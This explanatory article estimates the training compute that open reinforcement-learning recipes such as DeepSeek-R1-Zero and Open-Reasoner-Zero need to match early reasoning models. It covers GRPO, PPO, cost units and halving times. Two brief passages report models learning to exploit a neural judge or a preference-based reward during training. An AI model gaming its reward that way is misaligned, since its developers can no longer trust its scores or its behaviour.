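# How much training compute open reinforcement-learning recipes need to match early reasoning models

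## How reasoning training works and how its compute is counted

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The company credited the model's skill at mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is adjusted to make successful attempts more likely. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows accuracy rising steadily with training compute, but OpenAI did not disclose how much it had used. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model of similar strength, and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Universities and companies soon began to publish their own recipes, often claiming comparable scores with far less computation. Whether those claims hold up depends a good deal on what computation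 each group counted and which model it started from.

### The training loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are internal numbers that training changes. The models relevant here have about a billion to about a trillion parameters. In pre-training, developers adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the text of web pages and books. The result is called a base model.

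Reasoning training then adds a loop. The training program picks a question whose answer it can check and has the model write several responses, with some randomness so they differ. It scores each response by a fixed rule. Then it changes the parameters slightly to make the better responses more probable and the worse ones less probable, and repeats the process with new questions. Nearly everything in the published recipes is a variation on this loop.

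Researchers call a score computed by such a rule a verifiable reward. Lambert's *Lecture 5*, from a course on this kind of training, gives two examples. When the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, the program extracts its final answer and awards 1 if it equals 77. When the model is asked to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the function and checks that the tenth number is 55. Neither check grades the reasoning that led to the answer. DeepSeek added a reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning inside the designated tags. For reasoning tasks, it avoided using a second neural network as judge because a model can learn to exploit the judge's flaws in large-scale training, and because retraining the judge takes additional compute. The additional compute matters because such a judge is usually about as large as the model in training, as Raschka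 notes in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*.

Suppose the model writes 16 responses to one question, the number DeepSeek used, and 4 are correct. The average score is 0.25, so each correct response scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. This difference, called the advantage, determines the direction and size of each response's effect on the parameters. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides the difference by the spread of scores in the group. If all 16 responses are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, although the responses took just as long to generate.

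Training programs usually generate responses in large rounds, then make several changes to the model's parameters, called update steps, from each round. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses per round, split them into 16 batches of 512, and took one update step per batch. Other groups chose quite different numbers.

### Base models and distilled models as starting points

Running the loop directly on a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions, is called zero RL. DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. During training, the model's score on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer, although it was not rewarded for length.

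The "zero" refers only to the missing fine-tuning, not to the base model's pre-training data. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pre-trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Lambert reports that this kind of reasoning training seems to have become viable only with models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that the starting model has to be fairly good before the training can improve it much.

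The main alternative is to start from a distilled model. Here a strong reasoning model writes out solutions, and developers fine-tune a smaller model to predict that text, token by token, much as in pre-training. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning, and used them to fine-tune six existing models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It ran no reinforcement learning on those six. Other groups then did. Raschka describes one team that took the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ran the loop with 7,000 examples and a compute budget of $42, and passed o1-preview on the same mathematics test. The $42 did not pay for DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning the small model had already absorbed. (DeepSeek-R1 itself falls somewhere between the two approaches: DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked examples, then alternated reinforcement learning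 with more fine-tuning.)

### The tests and the scores to match

The mathematics test is AIME 2024, from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest for strong high-school students with two papers of 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it by exact match. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reports on its results page *AIME* that the median contestant gets between 4 and 6 of 15 right. A year's set has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points and small differences in score mean little.

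The usual test for programming is *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), which collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records the date of each contest to catch memorisation. A program counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test, and each problem has about 17 on average. When Jain and colleagues plotted scores by month, an earlier DeepSeek model did markedly worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, which strongly suggests that older problems had been in its training data. Evaluators therefore use problems dated after a model's training text ends, and because their date windows differ, there is no single LiveCodeBench score. DeepSeek used problems from August 2024 to January 2025, while *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) uses one window ending in February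 2025 and another from February to May 2025.

The percentages below became the scores to match. The scores for o1-preview and o1 come from OpenAI, and those for the two DeepSeek models come from *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek took the figures for o1-1217, the December 2024 version of o1, from official reports instead of testing the model.

| Model | AIME 2024, one answer per question | AIME 2024, majority of 64 answers | LiveCodeBench, August 2024 to January 2025 |
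|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 | – |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 | – |
| o1-1217 | 79.2 | – | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9 | – | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | – | 65.9 |

To match o1-preview on mathematics, a recipe needs to score about 45%; to match DeepSeek-R1, it needs just under 80%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with zero RL, scores within two points of DeepSeek-R1 on AIME but trails it by 16 points on coding, as measured by LiveCodeBench.

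A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so DeepSeek measured accuracy with "one answer per question" by sampling 64 answers to each AIME question and reporting the average accuracy, often written avg@64. A majority vote instead grades only the most common of the 64 answers, which raised o1's score by nine points with no further training. OpenAI got o1 to 93% by generating 1,000 answers per question and ranking them with a learned scoring function.

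Current models score far above these older targets. Vals AI has stopped running AIME on new models because the scores have saturated. In its final ranking, from April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 98.13%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.96% and o1 scored 71.46%. Those figures pool the 2024 and 2025 exams. On AIME 2024 alone, *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports 89.06% for a trillion-parameter model trained with zero RL.

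A test on which the leading models all score in the high nineties is useless for ranking them, but it can still measure how much compute it takes to reach a lower score. The targets used here, 45% and 80%, are both well inside the test's range. The weak point is memorisation, because the exam has been public since early 2024 and a newer starting model's training data is more likely to include the questions and answers.

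### Four ways to state the cost

An imaginary training run can illustrate the different units. The run trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100,000 responses averaging 5,000 tokens each.

Most training charts show update steps on the horizontal axis, but the number of steps depends on the batch size. If the group feeds 512 responses into each update, its run takes about 195 steps; with 64, it takes about 1,560 to process the same amount of generated text. In the Interconnects newsletter post *Recent reasoning research*, Lambert warned against comparing steps across recipes. Besides batch size, he listed the number of updates made from each round and how well the questions suit the particular model. Step counts can also mislead within one project. In *Ring-Zero*, sampling more responses per question brought faster progress per step but took more wall-clock time.

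Counting responses removes the batch-size problem but doesn't account for response length or model size. A 30,000-token answer takes far more compute to generate than a 500-token one. At the same length, 100,000 responses from a 32-billion-parameter model take about 21 times as much arithmetic as 100,000 from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. One can also choose whether to count responses that the program generates and then discards, for instance because every answer to a question was correct.

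GPU-hours are the measure that most closely tracks what training costs in money. A GPU is the processor that does the computation, and eight of them running for ten hours make 80 GPU-hours. But the total depends on the hardware and software as well as the recipe. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many groups rent, can do roughly three times as much 16-bit arithmetic per hour as the older A100. The H800, a version of the H100 made for export to China, matches it in arithmetic but has slower connections between chips. Chips may also sit idle much of the time. In the training of Olmo 3, an openly documented model that Lambert helped to build, the GPUs that updated the parameters were idle about 75% of the time because generating the responses was the slow part. A group that speeds up generation can cut its GPU-hours a lot while its model learns exactly as much from each response as before. This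 saves money, but it doesn't show whether the learning algorithm has improved.

The last unit, the FLOP, is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication or one addition. It does not depend on the hardware. Few groups report it for reinforcement learning, but a rough estimate is easy:

FLOP ≈ responses × mean length in tokens × active parameters × 8

The 8 is the sum of 2 operations for generating a token and 6 for training on it. To generate a token, the model uses each active parameter for about one multiplication and one addition. To train on that token, the program runs the model forwards again (2 operations), then works backwards through it to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward run (4). "Active" parameters are those used to produce a given token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of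 its parts, so only a small fraction of its parameters are active. DeepSeek-V3-Base, for example, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active.

The imaginary run generates 100,000 responses of 5,000 tokens each, or 5 × 10⁸ tokens. Multiplying that by 1.5 × 10⁹ parameters and by 8 gives 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An H100 that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a tenth of its rated peak, would finish in 60,000 seconds, or just under 17 hours.

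The formula is only a rule of thumb, and the errors can run in both directions:

- The mean length has to be the mean over the whole run. Responses tend to grow during training, and the maximum length that a group allows is no substitute. DeepSeek raised its limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens partway through the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run.
- Each new token also requires the model to look back over all the earlier ones, and the formula leaves this work out. For a small model that writes tens of thousands of tokens per response it can rival everything else.
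- Some algorithms run a second model alongside the first, either to keep the training from drifting too far or to predict scores. That can turn the 8 into 10 or considerably more.
- A response that the program generates and throws away costs 2 per parameter and token instead of 8, while one that it trains on twice costs 14.

Compute measured in FLOP can also differ greatly from compute measured in GPU-hours for the same run. Under the formula, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP. Yet Lambert puts the compute for generation in Olmo 3 at 5 to 14 times that for training, a ratio that makes sense mainly as a measure of GPU time. Generating text one token at a time uses a GPU inefficiently because the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. A recipe that uses a tenth of another's GPU-hours therefore may not use fewer FLOP.

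### Halving time

Suppose one recipe reaches a target score at cost C1, and a later one reaches the same score at cost C2. If the time between them is Δt, and the required compute has been falling at a steady rate, then the time it takes to fall by half is

T = Δt · ln 2 / ln(C1/C2)

The fraction ln(C1/C2) / ln 2 is the number of halvings between the two compute figures, and the formula divides the elapsed time by that number. If compute drops from 8 units to 1 in nine months, it has halved three times, and T is three months. If the later recipe uses the same compute as the first, T is infinite. T is fairly sensitive to errors in the compute figures. If the first recipe in this example really used 4 units instead of 8, T becomes four and a half months. Any two points yield some value of T, so a single pair of recipes cannot show a steady trend.

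T is meaningful only if both recipes start from the same model. DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-R1-Zero at $202,000, at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Going from $202,000 to the $42 run takes about twelve halvings, and the two results appeared two months apart, which would give a halving time of about five days. That figure is an artefact of the comparison, because the $42 run started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, and its target was o1-preview's 45%, far below DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 78%.

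The test must also stay the same, with questions from the same year for AIME and the same date window for LiveCodeBench. Problems from one window may be harder than those from another, or more familiar to the model.

The scoring method also matters. A recipe that reaches 75% by majority vote over 64 responses per question has not matched an o1 that averages 74% on single answers. It has moved some of the compute from training to use, and none of the four units above includes that compute.

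### The final run and the work before it

Published costs nearly always cover only the final run. DeepSeek's cost table includes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, creating fine-tuning data and training DeepSeek-R1. It leaves out pre-training the base model and the experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model that, according to DeepSeek, gave the company the confidence to scale up.

The final run's compute is the right figure for anyone who wants to repeat a known result. It greatly understates the compute needed to discover that result, because it omits the failed runs and the search for settings that work. This also skews comparisons over time. Groups that came after DeepSeek could read which algorithm it had used, how many responses it had sampled per question and what learning rate it had chosen, so they did not have to spend compute finding out. Some of the fall in final-run compute may therefore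 be due to experiments that an earlier group had already run.

Preparing the questions can also take a lot of compute. Lambert notes that many groups first sample several responses from the model to every candidate question and keep the questions it answers correctly about 20% to 80% of the time, since questions that are too easy or too hard produce few useful advantages. If the group in the example above had screened 50,000 questions with 16 responses each, it would have generated 800,000 responses before the first update step. Screening requires only generation, so at the same mean length it would have used 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, twice as much as the training run.

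## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: the result to match and what it cost

DeepSeek published GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), nearly a year before DeepSeek-R1, as an alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the language model itself, to predict how well a response will score. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with the others in its group. This mostly saves memory and computation per response, rather than helping the model learn more from each one. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that on MATH, a set of competition problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO at its usual settings but nearly caught up after DeepSeek tuned one parameter.

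### The GRPO objective

For each question, the program samples G responses and gives response i a score rᵢ. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model now assigns to the response, sᵢ the probability it assigned when it generated the response, and fᵢ the probability that a frozen reference copy of the model assigns. Each update moves the parameters in the direction that increases

J = (1/G) Σᵢ [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β(xᵢ − ln xᵢ − 1) ]

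averaged over the questions in the batch, where

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores), ρᵢ = pᵢ/sᵢ and xᵢ = fᵢ/pᵢ.

Aᵢ is the advantage. If one response in a group of four is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If two of the four are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. A single correct response in a group of 16 gets +3.87 and the other 15 get −0.26 each, so dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare correct response a large advantage.

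DeepSeek's extra reward for putting the reasoning inside the right tags can change this. Suppose one of the four responses has the right answer and the right tags (a score of 2), two have only the tags (1 each) and one has neither (0). The advantages are then +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the two wrong answers in the right format have no effect.

The ratio ρᵢ compares how likely the model is to produce a response now with how likely it was when it generated that response. The ratio equals 1 at the first update after each generation round, but DeepSeek made 16 updates per round, so the model had changed slightly by the last one. The clip limits how much the older responses can change the model. With ε = 0.2, for example, a correct response stops having any effect once the model has become 20% more likely to produce it, and a wrong response does so once the model has become 20% less likely to produce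 it.

DeepSeek used a far looser limit in at least one stage. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account in Nature, gives ε as 10 for the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 but gives no value for R1-Zero. With ε at 10, a correct response keeps affecting training until it is 11 times as likely as before. The lower limit, 1 − 10 = −9, never applies because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. Guo and colleagues warn that a tight limit cuts off the learning signal from many tokens, while a loose one may make training unstable.

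The last part of the formula penalizes drift from the reference model. The penalty estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when the two models agree. If the trained model gives a response half the probability that the reference gives it, xᵢ is 2 and the penalty is 2 − 0.69 − 1 = 0.31, which the program multiplies by β. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed drift within each 400-step stretch without keeping the model close to its starting point.

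*DeepSeekMath* writes the same objective as a sum over tokens, each with its own ratio, and divides each response's sum by its length. A token in a long wrong response therefore counts less than one in a short wrong response. Two later recipes, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, address flaws that their developers found in GRPO.

### The R1-Zero run

Each update step used 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, the model generated 5.3 million responses in 650 rounds. The questions covered mathematics exams and competitions, programming contests, bug fixing, multiple-choice science, and logic puzzles.

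Guo and colleagues report that the average response length and the model's performance both jumped at step 8,200, when the longer length limit took effect. Majority voting raises the final AIME 2024 score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, reported a single-answer score of 71.0%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated from the charts that this run lasted about 8,000 steps. The 71.0% may therefore be the score from before the longer limit, and the remaining 2,200 steps may have added the other seven points. DeepSeek doesn't explain the change, and the LiveCodeBench score is 50.0% in both versions, which is a little odd if they describe different points in training. A recipe that reaches 71% matches the R1-Zero result from January 2025 but not the one in Nature.

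Accuracy on the easier MATH problems soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%. Late in the run, some of the easier questions probably gave no training signal because all 16 responses were correct.

The reported number of passes through the training data does not match DeepSeek's description of that data. At 32 questions per step, the run drew 332,800 questions. Guo and colleagues call this 1.6 passes, which implies a pool of about 208,000 questions, but the description lists only about 88,000 for reasoning. R1-Zero may have used a larger pool. The batch size of 512 seems safer to rely on than the number of passes, because DeepSeek states it for three separate runs.

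### From R1-Zero to DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it again in four stages. Guo and colleagues tested the model after each one:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 50.0 |
| R1 Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 57.5 |
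| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 63.5 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus a second round of reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 65.9 |

The first few thousand fine-tuning examples came mostly from R1-Zero's responses. DeepSeek kept those with correct answers and a readable format, then had human annotators and another language model rewrite them in a more natural style. Fine-tuning on these examples produced a model that scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME but was better at coding. The next stage, reinforcement learning, used the same batch size as R1-Zero and added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek does not say how many steps this stage took.

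According to *DeepSeek-R1*, Dev2 then generated most of the reasoning examples for the next round of fine-tuning, which again started from the base model. The resulting model, Dev3, scored 78.1% on AIME, although it had not itself been trained with reinforcement learning. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps and aimed mainly at general helpfulness. DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the final 400 steps, because the model began to exploit them when they were used for longer.

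For comparing compute, R1-Zero is the cleaner target, because it has one starting model and one training method.

### The disclosed cost

DeepSeek published its costs in September 2025, in the supplement to the Nature article. It trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours and R1 on the same machines for about 80 hours:

| Part of the work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
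| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The supplement gives R1's training time as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours". Four full days would be 96 hours, or about 49,000 GPU-hours, but the table uses the 80-hour figure.

CTV News, carrying a Reuters report, wrote that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on R1 and trained it for 80 hours. The dollar figure is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price, not a record of what DeepSeek paid. More than two-thirds of those GPU-hours went into R1-Zero. The $82,000 listed for R1 alone would not be enough to reproduce it, because R1's first fine-tuning examples came from R1-Zero.

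The total excludes the cost of the base model, which was about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Epoch AI calculates that pre-training took 2.66 million H800-hours, so the R1-Zero run added about 4% to that GPU time.

DeepSeek ran its earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s, but gives no hours or cost for them. It had also tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their responses grew longer and more repetitive, with no meaningful improvement on AIME. DeepSeek also had no success with scoring each step of the reasoning or with searching through possible continuations as game-playing programs do.

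### Correcting the January 2025 estimate

Before any of these figures were public, Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero had taken 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. It multiplied the number of steps by the questions per step, the responses per question, the mean response length, the active parameters and 8 operations:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × (37 × 10⁹) × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI calculates its 8 differently from the general formula above. It counts 4 operations for the backward pass and 4 instead of 2 for generating each token, because DeepSeek-V3's attention mechanism uses an unusual amount of arithmetic.

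The January paper did not state the batch size, so Epoch AI borrowed 1,024 questions and 64 responses per question from DeepSeek's earlier work, and named this as the biggest uncertainty in the calculation. It thought that the real number of questions might be 512, which would have halved the estimate. The real batch was far smaller. With the disclosed numbers and the same assumed mean length of 4,000 tokens, the formula gives

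10,400 × 32 × 16 × 4,000 × (37 × 10⁹) × 8 ≈ 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

or about a hundredth of the original estimate. The batch accounts for a factor of 128, and the extra 2,400 steps take a little of that back.

The misreading is understandable, because *DeepSeekMath* gives 64 responses per question and a training batch size of 1,024 without specifying whether the 1,024 are questions or responses. Epoch AI took them to be questions. If they are responses, like the 512 in R1-Zero's batch, Epoch AI's other assumptions give just under 10²² FLOP, close to the corrected figure.

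The 4,000-token average is the weakest part of the correction, because Epoch AI read it off the January chart and responses became longer after step 8,200. If they averaged 15,000 tokens from then on (a guess, since DeepSeek doesn't give the mean as a number), the mean over the whole run would be about 6,300 tokens and the total 1.0 × 10²² FLOP. No plausible response length would bring the total up to the original estimate. Even if every response had run to the maximum allowed, the same formula would give only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, though attention over such long responses would add to that.

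The GPU-hours provide a separate check on the original estimate. Running 512 GPUs for 198 hours gives 3.65 × 10⁸ GPU-seconds. Epoch AI takes the H800's peak as 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that DeepSeek used in pre-training. At that rate, the cluster could have carried out at most 5.5 × 10²³ operations, fewer than the original estimate requires. A faster version of the chip peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, but it would have had to average 84% of that peak over all 198 hours to reach the estimate. Epoch AI puts the average for DeepSeek's pre-training run at 23% of peak.

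The corrected estimate implies that the GPUs ran at only 1% to 2% of their peak, which is believable even though Epoch AI had dismissed 5% as unrealistic. Training took 198 hours for 650 rounds, or about 18 minutes per round, and each GPU's share of a round was just 16 responses. At 50 tokens per second, the speed that Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek's public service, a 4,000-token response takes 80 seconds and one of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes. The updates had to wait for the last response in the round, so a few very long ones could leave much of the cluster idle. These times are only indicative, because DeepSeek used a faster way of generating text, partly to shorten this wait.

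Epoch AI's dollar estimate was much closer. Epoch put the cost of R1-Zero at about $1 million, and DeepSeek later reported $202,000. Epoch had assumed too many operations, but it had also assumed that the GPUs ran far more efficiently than they did, so the two errors partly cancelled.

A fuller count would add the forward pass during training and the pass through the reference model, at 2 operations each, raising the 8 operations to 12 and the total to between 0.9 and 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. A round 10²² is therefore a reasonable figure for R1-Zero, probably right to within a factor of two. That is about 0.3% of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI calculates for pre-training, whereas the original estimate implied 20%. The correction greatly affects halving times, because a comparison that starts from 6.1 × 10²³ instead of 10²² includes about six halvings that later recipes did not achieve.

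### The 32-billion-parameter run

Few open groups could train a model with 671 billion parameters, so most compare their results with a smaller DeepSeek run. DeepSeek applied zero RL to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, to test whether a smaller model could do as well with reinforcement learning as with distillation. It called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B (Qwen2.5-32B-Zero in the later version of the paper).

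The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, slightly above o1-preview, or 60.0% with a majority vote. It scored 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The same base model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's responses, with no reinforcement learning, scored 72.6% on AIME and 57.2% on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on smaller models takes enormous computing power and may still fall short of distillation.

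In January 2025 DeepSeek said only that this run took more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science questions. DAPO uses that number to claim a higher score in half the update steps. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* adds that the run used the same batch and round sizes as R1-Zero, a maximum length of 32,768 tokens throughout and a slightly lower learning rate. Each step is one update, not one generation round, so the run used at least 5.1 million responses. Counting the steps as rounds would overstate that total by a factor of 16.

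DeepSeek has published neither the GPU-hours nor the mean response length for the Qwen-32B run. If the responses averaged 4,000 tokens, the general formula gives about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. R1-Zero's figure at the same length is close, at 6.3 × 10²¹, because DeepSeek-V3-Base activates 37 billion parameters per token and Qwen activates all 32 billion of its own. The two runs generated almost the same number of responses and perhaps used similar compute, but they ended 31 points apart on AIME. Their GPU-hours could still differ a lot because the larger model has to be spread over many more chips, so R1-Zero's 101,000 hours are a poor basis for estimating the smaller model's.

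## Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo: the first open replications

Open groups began repeating DeepSeek's experiment almost at once, at first on a small scale. On 25 January 2025, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) described a run that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba, on only 8,000 problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, was far larger. It applied zero RL to Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, and reported slightly higher scores than DeepSeek's model in a tenth of the training steps. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied one simple recipe to ten base models.

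### What the value model does

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used PPO, which, unlike GRPO, trains a second network called the value model or critic. This network estimates the final score from a partial response. Since a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the estimate is in effect the chance that the final answer will be correct.

PPO turns these estimates into a separate advantage for each token:

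Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Vₜ is the estimate just before token t, and rₜ is the reward for that token, which is zero until the last one. V is zero after the last token. With γ at 1, each δ is how much the expected reward rose or fell when the model wrote one token. A γ below 1 reduces the value of distant rewards, which encourages the model to stop early. λ sets how much weight later δs get.

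Hu and colleagues set both to 1. The estimates in between then cancel, leaving

Aₜ = R − Vₜ

where R is the final score. Suppose a correct response has three tokens, and the estimates before them are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The changes are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7 for the first token, the same as 1 − 0.3.

Many open PPO programs set λ to 0.95 by default, which works badly for long responses. At that setting, a change 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The actual score therefore has almost no direct effect on the opening of a response thousands of tokens long, and training there relies on the value model's estimates. When Hu and colleagues tried 0.95, the reward rose much more slowly and response length collapsed. DeepSeek also had to raise λ from 0.95 to 1 in its own test of PPO.

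GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, whereas a value model can identify where the response went wrong. Suppose the estimate for a wrong response starts at 0.3, rises to 0.6 after a promising step and falls to 0.05 after an algebra mistake. The advantages at those three points are −0.3, −0.6 and −0.05. The mistake gets the largest penalty because the model made it when the estimate was 0.6.

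DeepSeek doubted that a value model could predict the final score of a long response well from only part of it, because the model being trained may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. Hu and colleagues found that their value model did at least recognise responses stuck in a loop and give them low estimates. They also report that PPO penalised the repeated tokens more heavily than GRPO would have. That is a little surprising, since under the formula a wrong response with an estimate near zero gets an advantage near zero. Questions that the model got wrong every time may explain part of the gap, because GRPO gives no penalty for them.

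In Open-Reasoner-Zero's 7B comparison, PPO remained stable, but GRPO training broke down after about 240 steps, when responses began repeating themselves until they hit the length limit. Other evidence suggests that the particular setup was at fault, not GRPO itself. DeepSeek ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both algorithms and got similar results, with GRPO slightly ahead. However, if that test lasted about 100 steps, like their other 7B runs, it ended too early to show a late collapse.

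Training a value model alongside the language model takes twice the time and memory of training the language model alone, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field. The FLOP formula gives the same ratio for compute. A value model of equal size needs 2 operations per parameter and token to make its estimates and 6 to learn from the results, which raises the total from 8 to 16. Hu and colleagues updated the value model 12 times per generation round, but each update used a different part of the round, so the 12 updates together took no more arithmetic than a single pass.

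### The Open-Reasoner-Zero run

The rest of the recipe is simpler than DeepSeek's. Hu and colleagues removed the KL penalty, which slowed learning in their 7B tests and would have required running a reference model. They gave no separate reward for format, but the scoring program read answers only from inside designated tags. Responses without the tags scored zero, and the model soon learned to use them.

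The training set had 129,000 problems, mostly mathematics, with some computer-generated logic puzzles. It included past AIME questions, but only up to 2023. According to *Open Reasoner Zero* (2025), the project's code page, the team began with 57,000 problems and added 72,000 more, mainly from another open dataset. The number of problems seems to have mattered. A test run on 7,500 problems from MATH levelled off early, while a run on the 57,000 kept improving.

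Each step used 128 questions with 64 responses each, so the first 1,100 steps drew 140,800 questions, a little more than one pass through the data. The team then selected 13,000 problems that the 32B model had answered correctly fewer than 4 times in 64, and trained on those for another 100 steps while lowering the learning rate. This selection required no extra generation because the scores came from responses the model had already produced.

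| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 48.1 | 92.2 | 55.5 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 17.9 | 81.4 | 36.6 |

MATH500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. The 32B model's lead on AIME is about a third of one question. Hu and colleagues averaged 16 responses per question, and chance could move the average by a percentage point or two, so the two 32B models are best treated as equal. Both score above o1-preview's 44.6%, while the 7B model, trained in much the same way, scores far below it.

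The team also applied the recipe to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a distilled model that already scored 69.7% on AIME 2024. After 300 steps on the 13,000 hard problems, it scored 75.2%. That is 27 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, a model more than twice its size, with a quarter of the steps, almost entirely because its starting score was higher. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a similar case, in which reinforcement learning raised the 32B distilled model's score from 72.6% to 79.7%.

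### Counting responses instead of steps

The figure of "a tenth of the training steps" comes from comparing about 1,200 steps with DeepSeek's 10,000 or more. The ratio is nearer an eighth and, more importantly, the steps were very different sizes.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per update step | 32 | 128 |
| Responses per question | 16 | 64 |
| Responses per update step | 512 | 8,192 |
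| Update steps | over 10,000 | about 1,200 |
| Total responses | over 5.1 million | about 9.8 million |

Open-Reasoner-Zero took an eighth as many steps as DeepSeek's run but generated nearly twice as many responses. Both groups generated 8,192 responses per round, but Hu and colleagues updated the language model once per round, while DeepSeek updated it 16 times. DeepSeek's run took about 625 rounds and theirs took 1,200.

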